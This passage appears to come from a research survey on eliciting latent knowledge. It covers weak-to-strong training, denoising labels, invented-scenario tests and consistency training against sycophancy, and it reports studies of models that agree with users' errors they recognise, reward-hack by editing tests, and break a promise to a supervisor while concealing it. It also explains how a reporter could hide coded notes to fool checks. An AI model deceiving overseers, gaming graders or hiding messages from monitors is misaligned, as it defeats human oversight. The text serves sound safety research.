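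The researchers also found, more hopefully, that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. But no student had been trained to predict small models before the experiment, whereas a model trained on human writing has had a great deal of practice at predicting people. The researchers warn that this difference may make their results look better than they would be with human labellers.

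The researchers also tested artificial mistakes, some easy for the student to predict, some pure noise, and some a mixture. Students learned more of the truth when the mistakes were harder to imitate. But when the researchers added random noise to ordinary weak labels, students copied those labels less well, especially early in training, and ended up no more accurate.

The researchers also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers even where the label disagreed. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did not help on every task, and with smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also relies on the student's own first guess being the truth, when it could equally be a guess about what the labeller would say.

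Later theory explains when a student will copy its labeller. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises one family of results as

error of student ≤ error of teacher − (misfit − ε)

where the misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a leftover term. A student that reproduces the labels exactly has no misfit, so the formula promises it no improvement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations of how students avoid exact copying: the student can represent more than the teacher, it has stronger regularisation, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors.

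Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a simple class of models, a student inherits the part of its supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. This is a problem for reporters trained on human answers, because a model that has learned from human writing can probably represent human error very well.

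### Keeping mistakes out of the loss

The simplest remedy is to label only clear cases, as the SmartVault's developers do. This works only if the reporter extends what it learns to unclear cases. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives conditions under which a student can do this, even when its training leaves out every example on which its teacher had low confidence.

Training on only the examples the labeller is most confident about has had mixed results. Burns and colleagues kept the 5% to 20% of examples on which the small model that labelled them was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the small model's labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. For cases where the labels have a systematic bias, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a second round of training on the examples about which the model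 trained on those labels is most confident.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, did much better by training a small network to read the activations of the weak model that produced the labels and estimate how likely each label was to be right. They then trained the student only on the labels with the highest estimates. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of general-knowledge questions.

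| Labels used for training | 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student | 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels on which two weak models agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Weak labels that the small network trusts | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The weak labellers scored only 43.1% and 52.6% on the same questions, so filtering made up for nearly all of their mistakes. The small network needs some true labels for training, but these can come from a different set of questions in the same format. The network worked less well when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it from one task format to another, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

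Developers cannot read activations from a person, so they would have to rely on how sure the person seems. This is least reliable in the most important cases, because a convincing film of a diamond leaves the labeller feeling sure even if the diamond is gone.

A second remedy is to change the loss. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing each answer *A* with an alternative *A*′ and giving *A* a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. This loss still favours the simulator only when the labeller mistakenly judges an honest answer to be clearly worse than a false one.

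This loss doesn't penalize answers that express a probability enough. Even if the diamond does stay in the room, a forecast of 10% may not be clearly worse than one of 90%. Developers could avoid this problem by having the predictor generate many possible outcomes, asking the reporter for a plain answer about each, and counting the answers.

They could also train an AI critic to point out ways a labeller might be wrong. The labeller would then withhold judgment more often, which does no harm as long as the labeller is still confident in enough cases. An AI that can predict both the truth and the labeller's opinion should find such objections easily.

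If a few mistakes get through, developers may be able to find them by their effects. A handful of examples that turn an honest reporter into a simulator must have an unusually strong influence on its answers in cases where an honest reporter and a simulator would disagree. Existing methods can estimate each training example's influence on these answers, so developers could drop the most influential examples or relabel them more carefully. This works only if the reporter would be honest without those examples.

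Correcting labels can make a large difference. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies programs that decide which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Three standard systems had stayed at 79% to 83% accuracy for a decade. The researchers used a leading AI model to relabel the training data, then retrained the systems without changing anything else. Accuracy rose by several points on tests that had not been relabelled. If a reporter's training data were corrected this way, however, the AI doing the relabelling would have to be honest.

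### Modelling each labeller separately

Developers could also accept that a model will learn about its labellers, and try to confine that knowledge to a part they can remove. The statistical idea goes back to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 published a way to estimate several labellers' error rates without knowing any true answers. They treat the truth *t* about each case as unknown, and assume that labellers make their mistakes independently once the truth is fixed. The probability of a set of labels is then

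P(labels) = Σ over *t* of P(*t*) × Π over *j* of P(label from *j* | *t*)

A computer starts with rough guesses at the correct answers, uses them to estimate each labeller's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

An invented example shows why this can work. Three labellers answer yes/no questions, and each is equally likely to err in either direction. Anna and Ben agree 74% of the time, Anna and Carl 66%, and Ben and Carl 62%. For a labeller with accuracy *a*, let *b* = 2*a* − 1. The product of any two labellers' *b* values is twice their agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Anna's *b*² is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so her *b* is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Carl.

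Developers can build the same structure into a neural network. A shared part gives an answer, and a small extra part for each labeller turns that answer into the label that person would write. After training on everyone's raw labels, the developers keep only the shared part. In this line of work, *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) gives the model learned representations of its annotators.

The method removes each person's individual errors but keeps the errors they share. If Anna, Ben and Carl all mistake a film of a diamond for a real one, the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. The shared part of the network then learns what a typical labeller believes, so it may itself be a human simulator.

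Li and Cai show that no amount of unlabelled data can determine the best way to weight supervisors. If every supervisor's answer is the truth plus an error, adding some quantity to the truth and subtracting it from every error leaves the answers unchanged. They construct two worlds in which a pair of supervisors gives the same answers, but the best way to weight them differs between the worlds. Without some true labels, no method can distinguish the two.

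Deciding how much to trust each supervisor takes relatively few true labels, and the number depends on the supervisors rather than on the complexity of the student. In the SmartVault, though, these labels would have to include cases where every labeller is wrong, and nobody can supply true labels for tampering that nobody understands.

### Blurring what the model sees

Developers could also add noise to the model's input, for example by blurring the predictor's video while people label the sharp original. The Alignment Research Center's reply to the idea of hiding random parts of the input was that a simulator can still make the best guess available, and this applies to blurring too.

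Suppose the predictor concludes from the blurred video that there is a 70% chance the diamond is in the room. The labeller watches the sharp video and answers correctly. The reporter gives a probability *p* that the diamond is there, and its loss is −log₂ *p* bits if the label is "yes" and −log₂(1 − *p*) bits if it is "no". Its average loss is lowest when *p* is the probability it actually expects.

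| Reporter | Answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, which gives the predictor's own estimate | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| Simulator of a labeller who sees the blurred video and is 95% sure | 95% | 1.35 bits |
| Simulator that considers every sharp video the labeller might be watching | 70% | 0.88 bits |

Blurring the video defeats only a careless simulator. A careful one works out that the sharp video shows a diamond in 70% of the possible cases, and that the labeller will say "yes" in exactly those cases, so it has the same loss as the direct translator. The two give different answers only when the sharp video is itself misleading. For example, if the predictor is nearly certain that a thief has put up a flawless film of the diamond, the translator says that the diamond is gone, while the simulator says that it is safe because it expects the labeller to see a diamond.

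Blurring can even favour the simulator when developers keep only the labels that labellers are sure about. Suppose the diamond is present in 70 of 100 such videos, and the labeller is sure about all 70 but only 20 of the other 30. The developers keep 90 labels, of which 78% are "yes". A simulator that knows when labellers feel sure answers 78% and has a loss of 0.764 bits per label, while a translator that answers 70% has a loss of 0.786. Over 100,000 labels, the simulator's total loss is about 2,200 bits lower. The translator could learn to make the same correction, but it would have to learn when labellers feel sure.

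The amount of blur is also hard to choose. With a little, a good predictor can reconstruct the sharp video, and a reporter can simulate the labeller as before. With a lot, the predictor no longer knows what happened, so an honest reporter has little to report. The blur must also reach the predictor itself, because a reporter that reads the state of a predictor with the sharp video can recover what the labeller saw. (Noise added to the predictor's internal state has a different purpose, which is to erase hidden messages.)

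## Training on false scenarios and false opinions

A human simulator can cope with a blurred video because it can still estimate what the labeller saw. Estimating what the labeller knows would be harder if the labeller had invented a fact about the scene, since no camera would have recorded it. Abram Demski was the only entrant in the 2022 contest to win a prize for a training method based on this idea. In his method, developers alter the predictor's internal state until it describes an invented situation, then question the reporter as if the situation were real.

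### One invented theft

Suppose the predictor forecasts a night without a theft at the SmartVault. The predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal, and the reporter answers that it is there. The labeller asks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that would make the reporter answer that the diamond is gone but leave the video unchanged. The invented theft therefore has to include something that hides it, such as a screen in front of the camera.

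The predictor recalculates everything that follows from the change. The developers then reset the reporter so that it keeps no memory of the request, and show it the altered state. They ask where the diamond is and what a scale under the pedestal would read. In *ELK Thought Dump*, which sets out the proposal, Demski adds that the reporter must answer each question with no information about the other questions or any change to the predictor.

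A direct translator uses the altered state and answers that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator uses the unchanged video and answers that the diamond is safe. The labeller chose the scenario and knows the second answer is false, so training penalises the simulator.

Unlike the operator of a staged theft, the labeller doesn't need to know how the thief succeeded. "Gone" is the right label even if the predictor represents the theft in terms that nobody can follow. The reporter also can't easily guess what the labeller knows. To simulate a labeller who knows that the diamond is gone, it must first find that fact in the altered state, as the translator does.

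The follow-up questions test whether the change makes sense as a whole. If the diamond disappears, the scale should show a lower weight, but the previous night's patrol should stay the same. Asking for the smallest change is meant to ensure this, because rewriting unrelated facts would make the change larger than necessary. In the Alignment Research Center's version, the question and its new answer are chosen by the labeller or at random, and the labeller then judges whether the reporter's other answers are plausible.

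People's sense of what is plausible is an odd standard for a method meant to extract knowledge that people lack. Demski accepts this, but expects their judgments to provide some useful information. People may also be wrong about what causes what, so he suggests averaging the penalty over the causal theories they consider possible.

He had first considered a more direct test, comparing cause and effect inside the predictor's calculation with cause and effect in the world. This could work for a hurricane simulation, where a change in air pressure at one point spreads through the model much as it would through the storm. But a predictor also infers earlier events from later evidence, such as last night's events from today's evidence, and its calculation then runs in a different order from the events. Developers therefore have to change what the predictor believes, and they need a reporter to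 identify which change does that.

### Notes from the reporter to itself

The proposal depends on a small change being enough to remove the diamond from the predictor's state. It may not be enough if the predictor spreads information about the diamond over many places, or stores it as a list of statements in unpredictable positions. Removing the diamond might then require rewriting thousands of entries, and any smaller change would leave a contradictory state that even an honest reporter could not describe sensibly.

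The more serious counterexample is a reporter that reserves one part of the predictor's state for coded messages. The Alignment Research Center calls this part the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates an ordinary labeller. If somebody has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of a scenario, such as "the diamond is gone and the video hides it", and simulates a labeller who believes it.

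Writing this note changes very little, so a search for the smallest change will choose it over actually changing the diamond's location. The reset doesn't help, because the note is stored in the predictor's state and the reporter's fixed behavior includes reading it from there. The reporter then gives consistent answers about a theft that the predictor's state does not otherwise describe.

Demski noticed that such a reporter would look suspicious because it would read the same spot for every question, and wondered whether developers could use this to repair the method. But a reporter could also spread the note over many places.

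A simulator can avoid using notes if the labeller allows the video to change. It can propose a large change, in which the thief carries the diamond past the camera. The simulator then gives the same answer as the labeller, that the diamond is gone, and the penalty for the large change may be too small to matter.

### Erasing the notes

Developers could try to erase notes by adding a little random noise throughout the altered state before questioning the reporter. They would repeat this many times, count how often the answers changed, and run the same test on unaltered states. They would then penalize a reporter whose answers changed much more often on altered states.

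Noise can hurt a direct translator more than a simulator. The translator reads the state, so its answers should change whenever the noise changes what the state describes. A simulator can copy its note many times and include a record of the original state, which lets it keep giving the same answers. In a made-up example where noise corrupts one place in ten, a translator that needs 20 facts, each stored once, finds them all intact only 12% of the time. A simulator that writes a 20-bit note, copies each bit 15 times and takes the majority value recovers the whole note more than 99.9% of the time.

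Limiting how many places the alteration may change would reduce the copying. With a limit of 60 places, the simulator can make only three copies of each bit, and the note survives about 57% of the time. The limit is useful only if a genuine alteration is also small. If removing the diamond properly means changing 5,000 places, the limit rules out the genuine alteration but still allows the note.

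Another repair is to train several reporters independently and let one alter the state while another answers the questions. The second reporter has not learned the first one's code. When a pair fails, at least one of the two is a simulator, but the developers don't know which, so they penalise both. This still favours honest reporters. Among ten reporters, three honest and seven dependent on private notes, each honest one passes when paired with either of the other two honest ones, and each simulator fails with every partner. But the reporters may learn the same code because their training is similar, or training may produce a simulator that can break the others' codes.

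Developers could also combine the method with compression. One reporter alters the full state, a compressor discards whatever isn't needed to answer questions, and another reporter answers from what is left. Compression should remove any note from the first reporter to the second that is unrelated to the prediction. But training rewards the reporters for finding a way to communicate, because they pass or fail together, and they could hide the note in changes that do affect the prediction. Like the other repairs, compression makes it harder to send a note but doesn't prevent it.

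Developers could instead save the invented scenarios for a final audit, but a failed audit would show only that the model was a simulator and that they should start again.

### Opinions planted in prompts

Changing a model's input is a weaker version of the same operation, since the input affects the answer only through the state it produces. Researchers have tried something like this to reduce sycophancy in language models, the tendency to adopt a user's view even when it is wrong. They add a user's opinion that is wrong or unrelated to the truth to a question, then train the model not to be swayed by it.

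Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe an early version in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They first measured sycophancy in PaLM, a family of Google language models, using questions with no correct answer, such as political ones. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion-parameter and 62-billion-parameter models, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Training the smallest model to follow instructions raised agreement by 26.0%.

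The researchers also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without an opinion in the prompt, all the instruction-trained models except the smallest rejected nearly every sum. When the prompt included a user who agreed with the sum, these models tended to accept it.

To build training data, Wei and colleagues turned examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims. For instance, from the film review "this movie is great", which was labelled positive, they made either the true claim that the review is positive or the false claim that it is not. They invented a professor with a random name, age and university, who either agreed or disagreed with the claim. The training target was the correct verdict regardless of the professor's opinion, so a model that repeated that opinion would be right only by chance.

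The training data excluded every claim that the model had misjudged when no opinion was attached. If a model can't tell whether "foo + bar = baz" is true, the correct verdict is effectively random to it, and it may learn to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. The 62-billion-parameter model was almost always right about the false sums when trained with this filter, but behaved erratically without it.

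After this training, the models agreed with users less often, by 4.7% to 10.0%, on questions without a correct answer. The larger models rejected nearly all the false sums even when the user accepted them, although the training data contained no mathematics. But the smallest model began to accept every false sum, perhaps because it had passed the filter by guessing.

### Training a model to agree with itself

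Wei and colleagues needed to know which claims were true. Consistency training instead uses the model's own answer to the same question with no opinion attached. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, by Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), compares two forms of consistency training. The first records the model's answer to the plain question and trains the model to give that answer when a user has suggested a wrong one. The second trains the model's activations on the altered question to match those on the plain question, over the text after the last difference between the two.

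They first tested whether matching activations could help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on questions that included a user's wrong suggestion, and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they overwrote only one layer, it did so 65% of the time.

The table shows the share of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, on which each model avoided the user's wrong answer after training.

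| Model | Before training | Trained to match answers | Trained to match activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the plain questions mostly stayed about the same or rose a little. But when Irpan and colleagues used target answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it gave in to users more often than before.

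Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on recorded answers teaches a model to memorise their wording. In their method, the model writes its own answer to the prompt containing the opinion, and a frozen copy of the original model scores that answer after reading the plain question. For each word, or fragment of a word, the training signal is

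δ = log P(word | prompt with the opinion, trained model) − log P(word | plain prompt, frozen copy)

Lowering the average of δ makes the trained model write what the frozen copy would have written without the opinion. Across three models, this cut how often they adopted the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on recorded answers cut it to 11.2%. Training on recorded answers also made some models worse at other tasks, with one drop of 28 points on a mathematics test.

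One example from Han and colleagues is a question about how inflation affects saving, with the words "THE ANSWER IS C" inserted. The model trained on recorded answers reasoned to the wrong answer, C, without mentioning the insertion. The model trained by the newer method worked out the correct answer, D.

Both methods are limited by how well the model behaves on plain questions. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe. In their safety experiments, they kept only prompts that the model had originally handled well.

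### What the training changes

Most of these tests use only wrong opinions, so a model could pass them by ignoring opinions altogether. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines what happens when the user is right. It compares four kinds of consistency training on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three of them match answers, activations and attention patterns (which parts of the prompt the model draws on), respectively. The fourth, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards a model for giving the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

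All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less. On Gemma, matching answers and matching rates removed at least three quarters of the effect of wrong suggestions, and the other two methods removed about half. But the models also followed correct suggestions less. On questions that a model had got wrong on its own, the original models followed both right and wrong suggestions more than half of the time. After training they followed both far less, and the influence of each fell by about the same amount.

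Gupta and colleagues point out that each method's training loss is lowest when the model ignores the suggestion. In their data, only 239 of the 1,213 training suggestions were correct. Making the training target depend on whether the suggestion was correct mainly weakened the whole result.

The training's effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Every training prompt put it before the question. When the test prompts did the same, each method removed 80% to 100% of the influence of wrong suggestions. When the suggestion came after the answer options, matching activations or attention removed only 14% to 28%. The method of matching rates was least sensitive to position, at least on Llama. On Gemma, its apparent robustness came largely from the trained model's new tendency to answer D, which it did on 54% of questions with no suggestion. Every method transferred less well to other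 kinds of misleading hint, such as a planted earlier answer.

Earlier research had identified a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) that carry a suggestion to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they take without a suggestion, which corrected about 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So the trained models followed suggestions less often, but the same heads still carried suggestions to the answer.

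The models may also recognise a user's mistake while agreeing with it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve openly available models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that largely the same attention heads respond to a false statement whether the model is judging it or talking to a user who believes it. Disabling these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreeing with users' errors from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. Training two models against sycophancy cut it by 93% in one and 46% in the other, but the internal signal that separates true statements from false ones could be read about as well as before.

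This is encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge, since it suggests that a model's judgment of what is true persists under pressure to agree. But it also means that a fall in agreement does not by itself show how the model's reasoning has changed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that counting changed answers mixes up how far an opinion moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. A model could therefore score better after training only because it had become more confident in its answers.

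### The user and the labeller

Planted opinions remove the reward for copying the user whose view appears in the prompt, but a human simulator copies the labeller. Wei and colleagues train on labels from public datasets, so a model that predicts what the labellers would say fits their data perfectly. Consistency training uses the model's own earlier answer as the target, and that answer may already be a prediction of what people would say.

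Suppose developers train a reporter on questions about the SmartVault and add a user's random opinion to each prompt. They then ask the reporter about the thief behind the screen, and the user writes that the diamond looks safe.

| How the reporter answers | Fit to the training data | Answer about the theft |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats the user's opinion | Poor | Safe |
| It predicts what the labeller would conclude from the video | Perfect | Safe |
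| It translates the predictor's state | Perfect | Gone |

Training eliminates only the reporter in the first row. If the user wrote that the diamond was gone, the human simulator would confidently contradict the user, and this would count as a success in a sycophancy test scored against the labeller's answers.

In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. A planted opinion might be a comment in the code claiming that it works. A model can learn to ignore such comments and still predict the engineer's verdict, even on code with a fault the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the labeller makes mistakes that can be learned, any model that is as good as possible at earning the labeller's approval in all circumstances is a simulator of the labeller. Planted opinions do not affect this result, because it concerns the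 person giving the reward.

The user and the labeller can become entangled when the labeller is inclined to believe the user. For example, under the flawed reward in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the model earned 1 for rejecting a user's wrong sum and *s*, the evaluator's suggestibility, for accepting it. During training *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and accepting the wrong sum earned more whenever *s* was above 1, so a model could maximise its reward only by taking the evaluator's suggestibility into account.

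Real graders can also be swayed by a user's opinion. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during training in place of people. It measured how often a reward model that had scored the right answer higher would score a wrong one higher after the user suggested it. This happened on 20% to 37% of questions for one 8-billion-parameter model, depending on the dataset, and on 55% to 87% for an older model. Removing the direction in the activations that seemed to represent agreement with the user reduced the problem in many cases, but in one it raised the rate from 76% to 89%. If developers trained a model against planted opinions and then continued training with a grader like these, the later training would again reward agreement.

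A model can also pick up opinions that nobody states. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a test of 11 models on moral conflicts, in which the models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. The user may only have told the story from their own point of view, which leaves developers no sentence to delete and no version of the prompt without the opinion to train against. A labeller's opinion is even less visible because it may not appear in the prompt at all. To make that opinion unreliable, developers would have to change what the model believes about the labeller, for example by finetuning it on invented documents.

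## Planting false beliefs about the grader

Training a model on invented documents, a technique called synthetic document finetuning, can lead it to act as if their contents were true. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study that used this technique to change what models believed about their graders. A grader is whatever scores a model's output in training, such as a person, a program or another model.

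In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader internally and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as a model that pursues the intended goal. Human simulators and direct translators are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Reward-seeking is close to what Christiano called the instrumental policy.

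The graders in the study are automated programs that score code, so the results apply to human labellers only by analogy. The analogy is that a reward-seeker follows what its grader rewards, and a human simulator follows what its labeller believes, instead of what the score was meant to measure.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Suppose developers convince a model that its grader prefers Python's list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists, over ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too.

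Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents about an invented European Union regulation that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please other parties changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test could not show which party a model was trying to please.

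Their solution was to put the grader in conflict with someone else. They finetune one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they give both copies the same programming tasks. Let *f* be the use of comprehensions, *G* the grader and *D* the opposing party. The measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* when *G* prefers *f* and *D* prefers the opposite − rate of *f* when *G* prefers the opposite and *D* prefers *f*

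The gap is positive if the model shifts toward the grader's preference, negative if it shifts toward the opposing party's, and near zero if neither preference affects it. Both copies train on as much text favouring comprehensions as text favouring loops, so a general increase in attention to coding style should not produce a gap.

When averaging over several features, the researchers compare odds instead of percentages, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 93.1%, since each multiplies the odds by 1.5.

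The study used three opposing parties: users, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which the researchers included as a control because they expected it to have little effect on models. It also used three style choices with no correct answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code handles errors gracefully or stops immediately. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and each copy of the model trained on about 20 million tokens. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI acting on those preferences, because a model trained on such examples might just imitate them.

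### Why the belief is not in the prompt

Developers could avoid most of this effort by stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which sometimes exposes reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A model from late in a training run ignored the user and answered 4.

But prompts don't reliably measure how strong the tendency is. The planted preferences are false and often implausible, so a model may not believe them. It may also recognise the conflict as a test. One model chose the users' preference because it expected the test's graders to reward that choice. Another treated the stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, says prompted beliefs are bound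 to fail as a reliable measurement for this reason.

Højmark and colleagues tried the prompted version on the models they later finetuned. The grader gap did not grow over the training run, and it shrank on many comparisons. Its size depended on whether the conflict appeared in the user's message or in the developer's instructions. Models also often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt told them to reason about those preferences. The models reasoned more about being tested as training went on, so the prompted test seems to become less accurate as models improve.

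### What the o3 checkpoints did

The researchers tested four checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of six pairings of parties, three features and two directions.

The researchers ran these copies on 14 coding evaluations. One consisted of short Python problems and another of standard programming exercises. The other 12 placed a coding task inside a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or sabotage a script that would shut the model down. For this part of the study, they scored only the style of the code.

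On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three opposing parties, and the estimated probability of growth was essentially 100% for each. Gaps in conflicts that did not involve the grader stayed small and changed comparatively little, though the gap between users and EU law had probably grown (98%). Growth was clear on the short Python problems, but on one set of ethical dilemmas the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17%.

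The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. In this test, a model needs a particular restricted tool to finish its task, but to get permission to use any restricted tools, it must promise a supervisor never to use that one. It can finish the task only by breaking the promise. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences are swapped.

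| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, which would fail if the checkpoint kept its promise. It made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

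At the late checkpoint, nearly all of the change came from the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. The copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise about as often as the checkpoint had before finetuning on any documents. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because so much text about honesty made the models more honest in general. The early figures therefore don't reliably show how the early model behaved without finetuning, but the two copies can still be compared. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern.

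### Does the gap measure what it should?

Nobody knows in advance whom a real model is trying to please, so the researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. They finetuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every gap favoured the party the model had learned to please. On the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model's training rather than the measurement, because unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the finetuning had at least moved it towards users.

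Reward-hacking models provided a more independent test. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, and a model can do it out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about its grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models on programming tasks that rewarded any solution the tests accepted, and both had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how often the models wrote comprehensions on short Python problems. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, another model with downloadable weights, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so these models seem to have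 learned something broader than a few tricks.

The o3 trend might instead have arisen because later checkpoints remembered the documents better, and they did mention the planted preferences more often while reasoning. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each opposing party. But this check used little data, because on the ten evaluations added for o3 it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses.

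They also used other models to search about 80,000 responses for signs that a model suspected the planted information was fake, then read the most suspicious ones. They found one case, from a model trained to cheat. The search would have missed any doubts that a model didn't put into words.

The researchers list other limits. The evidence of growth comes from a single training run, and most tasks were short. They had to revise the documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, so if it showed no gap in a new model, they could not tell whether the model did not seek reward or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Differences between the documents about each party could also favour one of them, but would not explain a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

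A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a LessWrong post about the study, expected safety training to make a model favour the leadership's preferences. The commenter also found it odd for executives to have a firm policy on quotation marks. The honesty test avoids this second objection, since a company's leadership plausibly cares whether its models lie. Whether safety training has the expected effect remains open, because the o3 checkpoints had none.

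A similar design could help detect human simulators. Suppose a light in the SmartVault comes on at random. One copy of a reporter trains on documents in which labellers take the light as a sign of theft, and the other on documents in which they take it as a sign that the vault is secure. Both sets describe the light as random, so both copies learn the same things about the vault. The copies should give the same answers if the reporter is a direct translator, and different answers if it is a simulator that uses these beliefs. Matching answers would not rule out a simulator, however, because the reporter might have learned how labellers think from their labels and ignored the documents.

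### From measuring to preventing

Developers might also plant a false belief about labellers in a model before training a reporter, so that simulating the labellers gives wrong answers. Suppose the model comes to believe that labellers distrust any video recorded at night and always report the diamond as missing, when they actually judge such videos like any others. A human simulator that relies on this belief mispredicts the labels and is penalised, while a direct translator is not.

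But training can remove the penalty by correcting the belief, which is probably easier than turning the simulator into a translator. Suppose the false belief makes a simulator wrong about 5% of 100,000 yes/no labels. Fitting those labels then takes about 28,600 extra bits. Suppose also that describing how labellers really treat night videos takes 500 bits. Under Christiano's made-up figures of 1,000 bits for imitation and 10,000 for honesty, a simulator with the corrected belief takes 1,500 bits in total, still far fewer than honesty.

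| Reporter | Bits to describe it | Bits to correct its predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator that keeps the false belief | 1,000 | 28,600 | 29,600 |
| Simulator that has corrected it | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Direct translator | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

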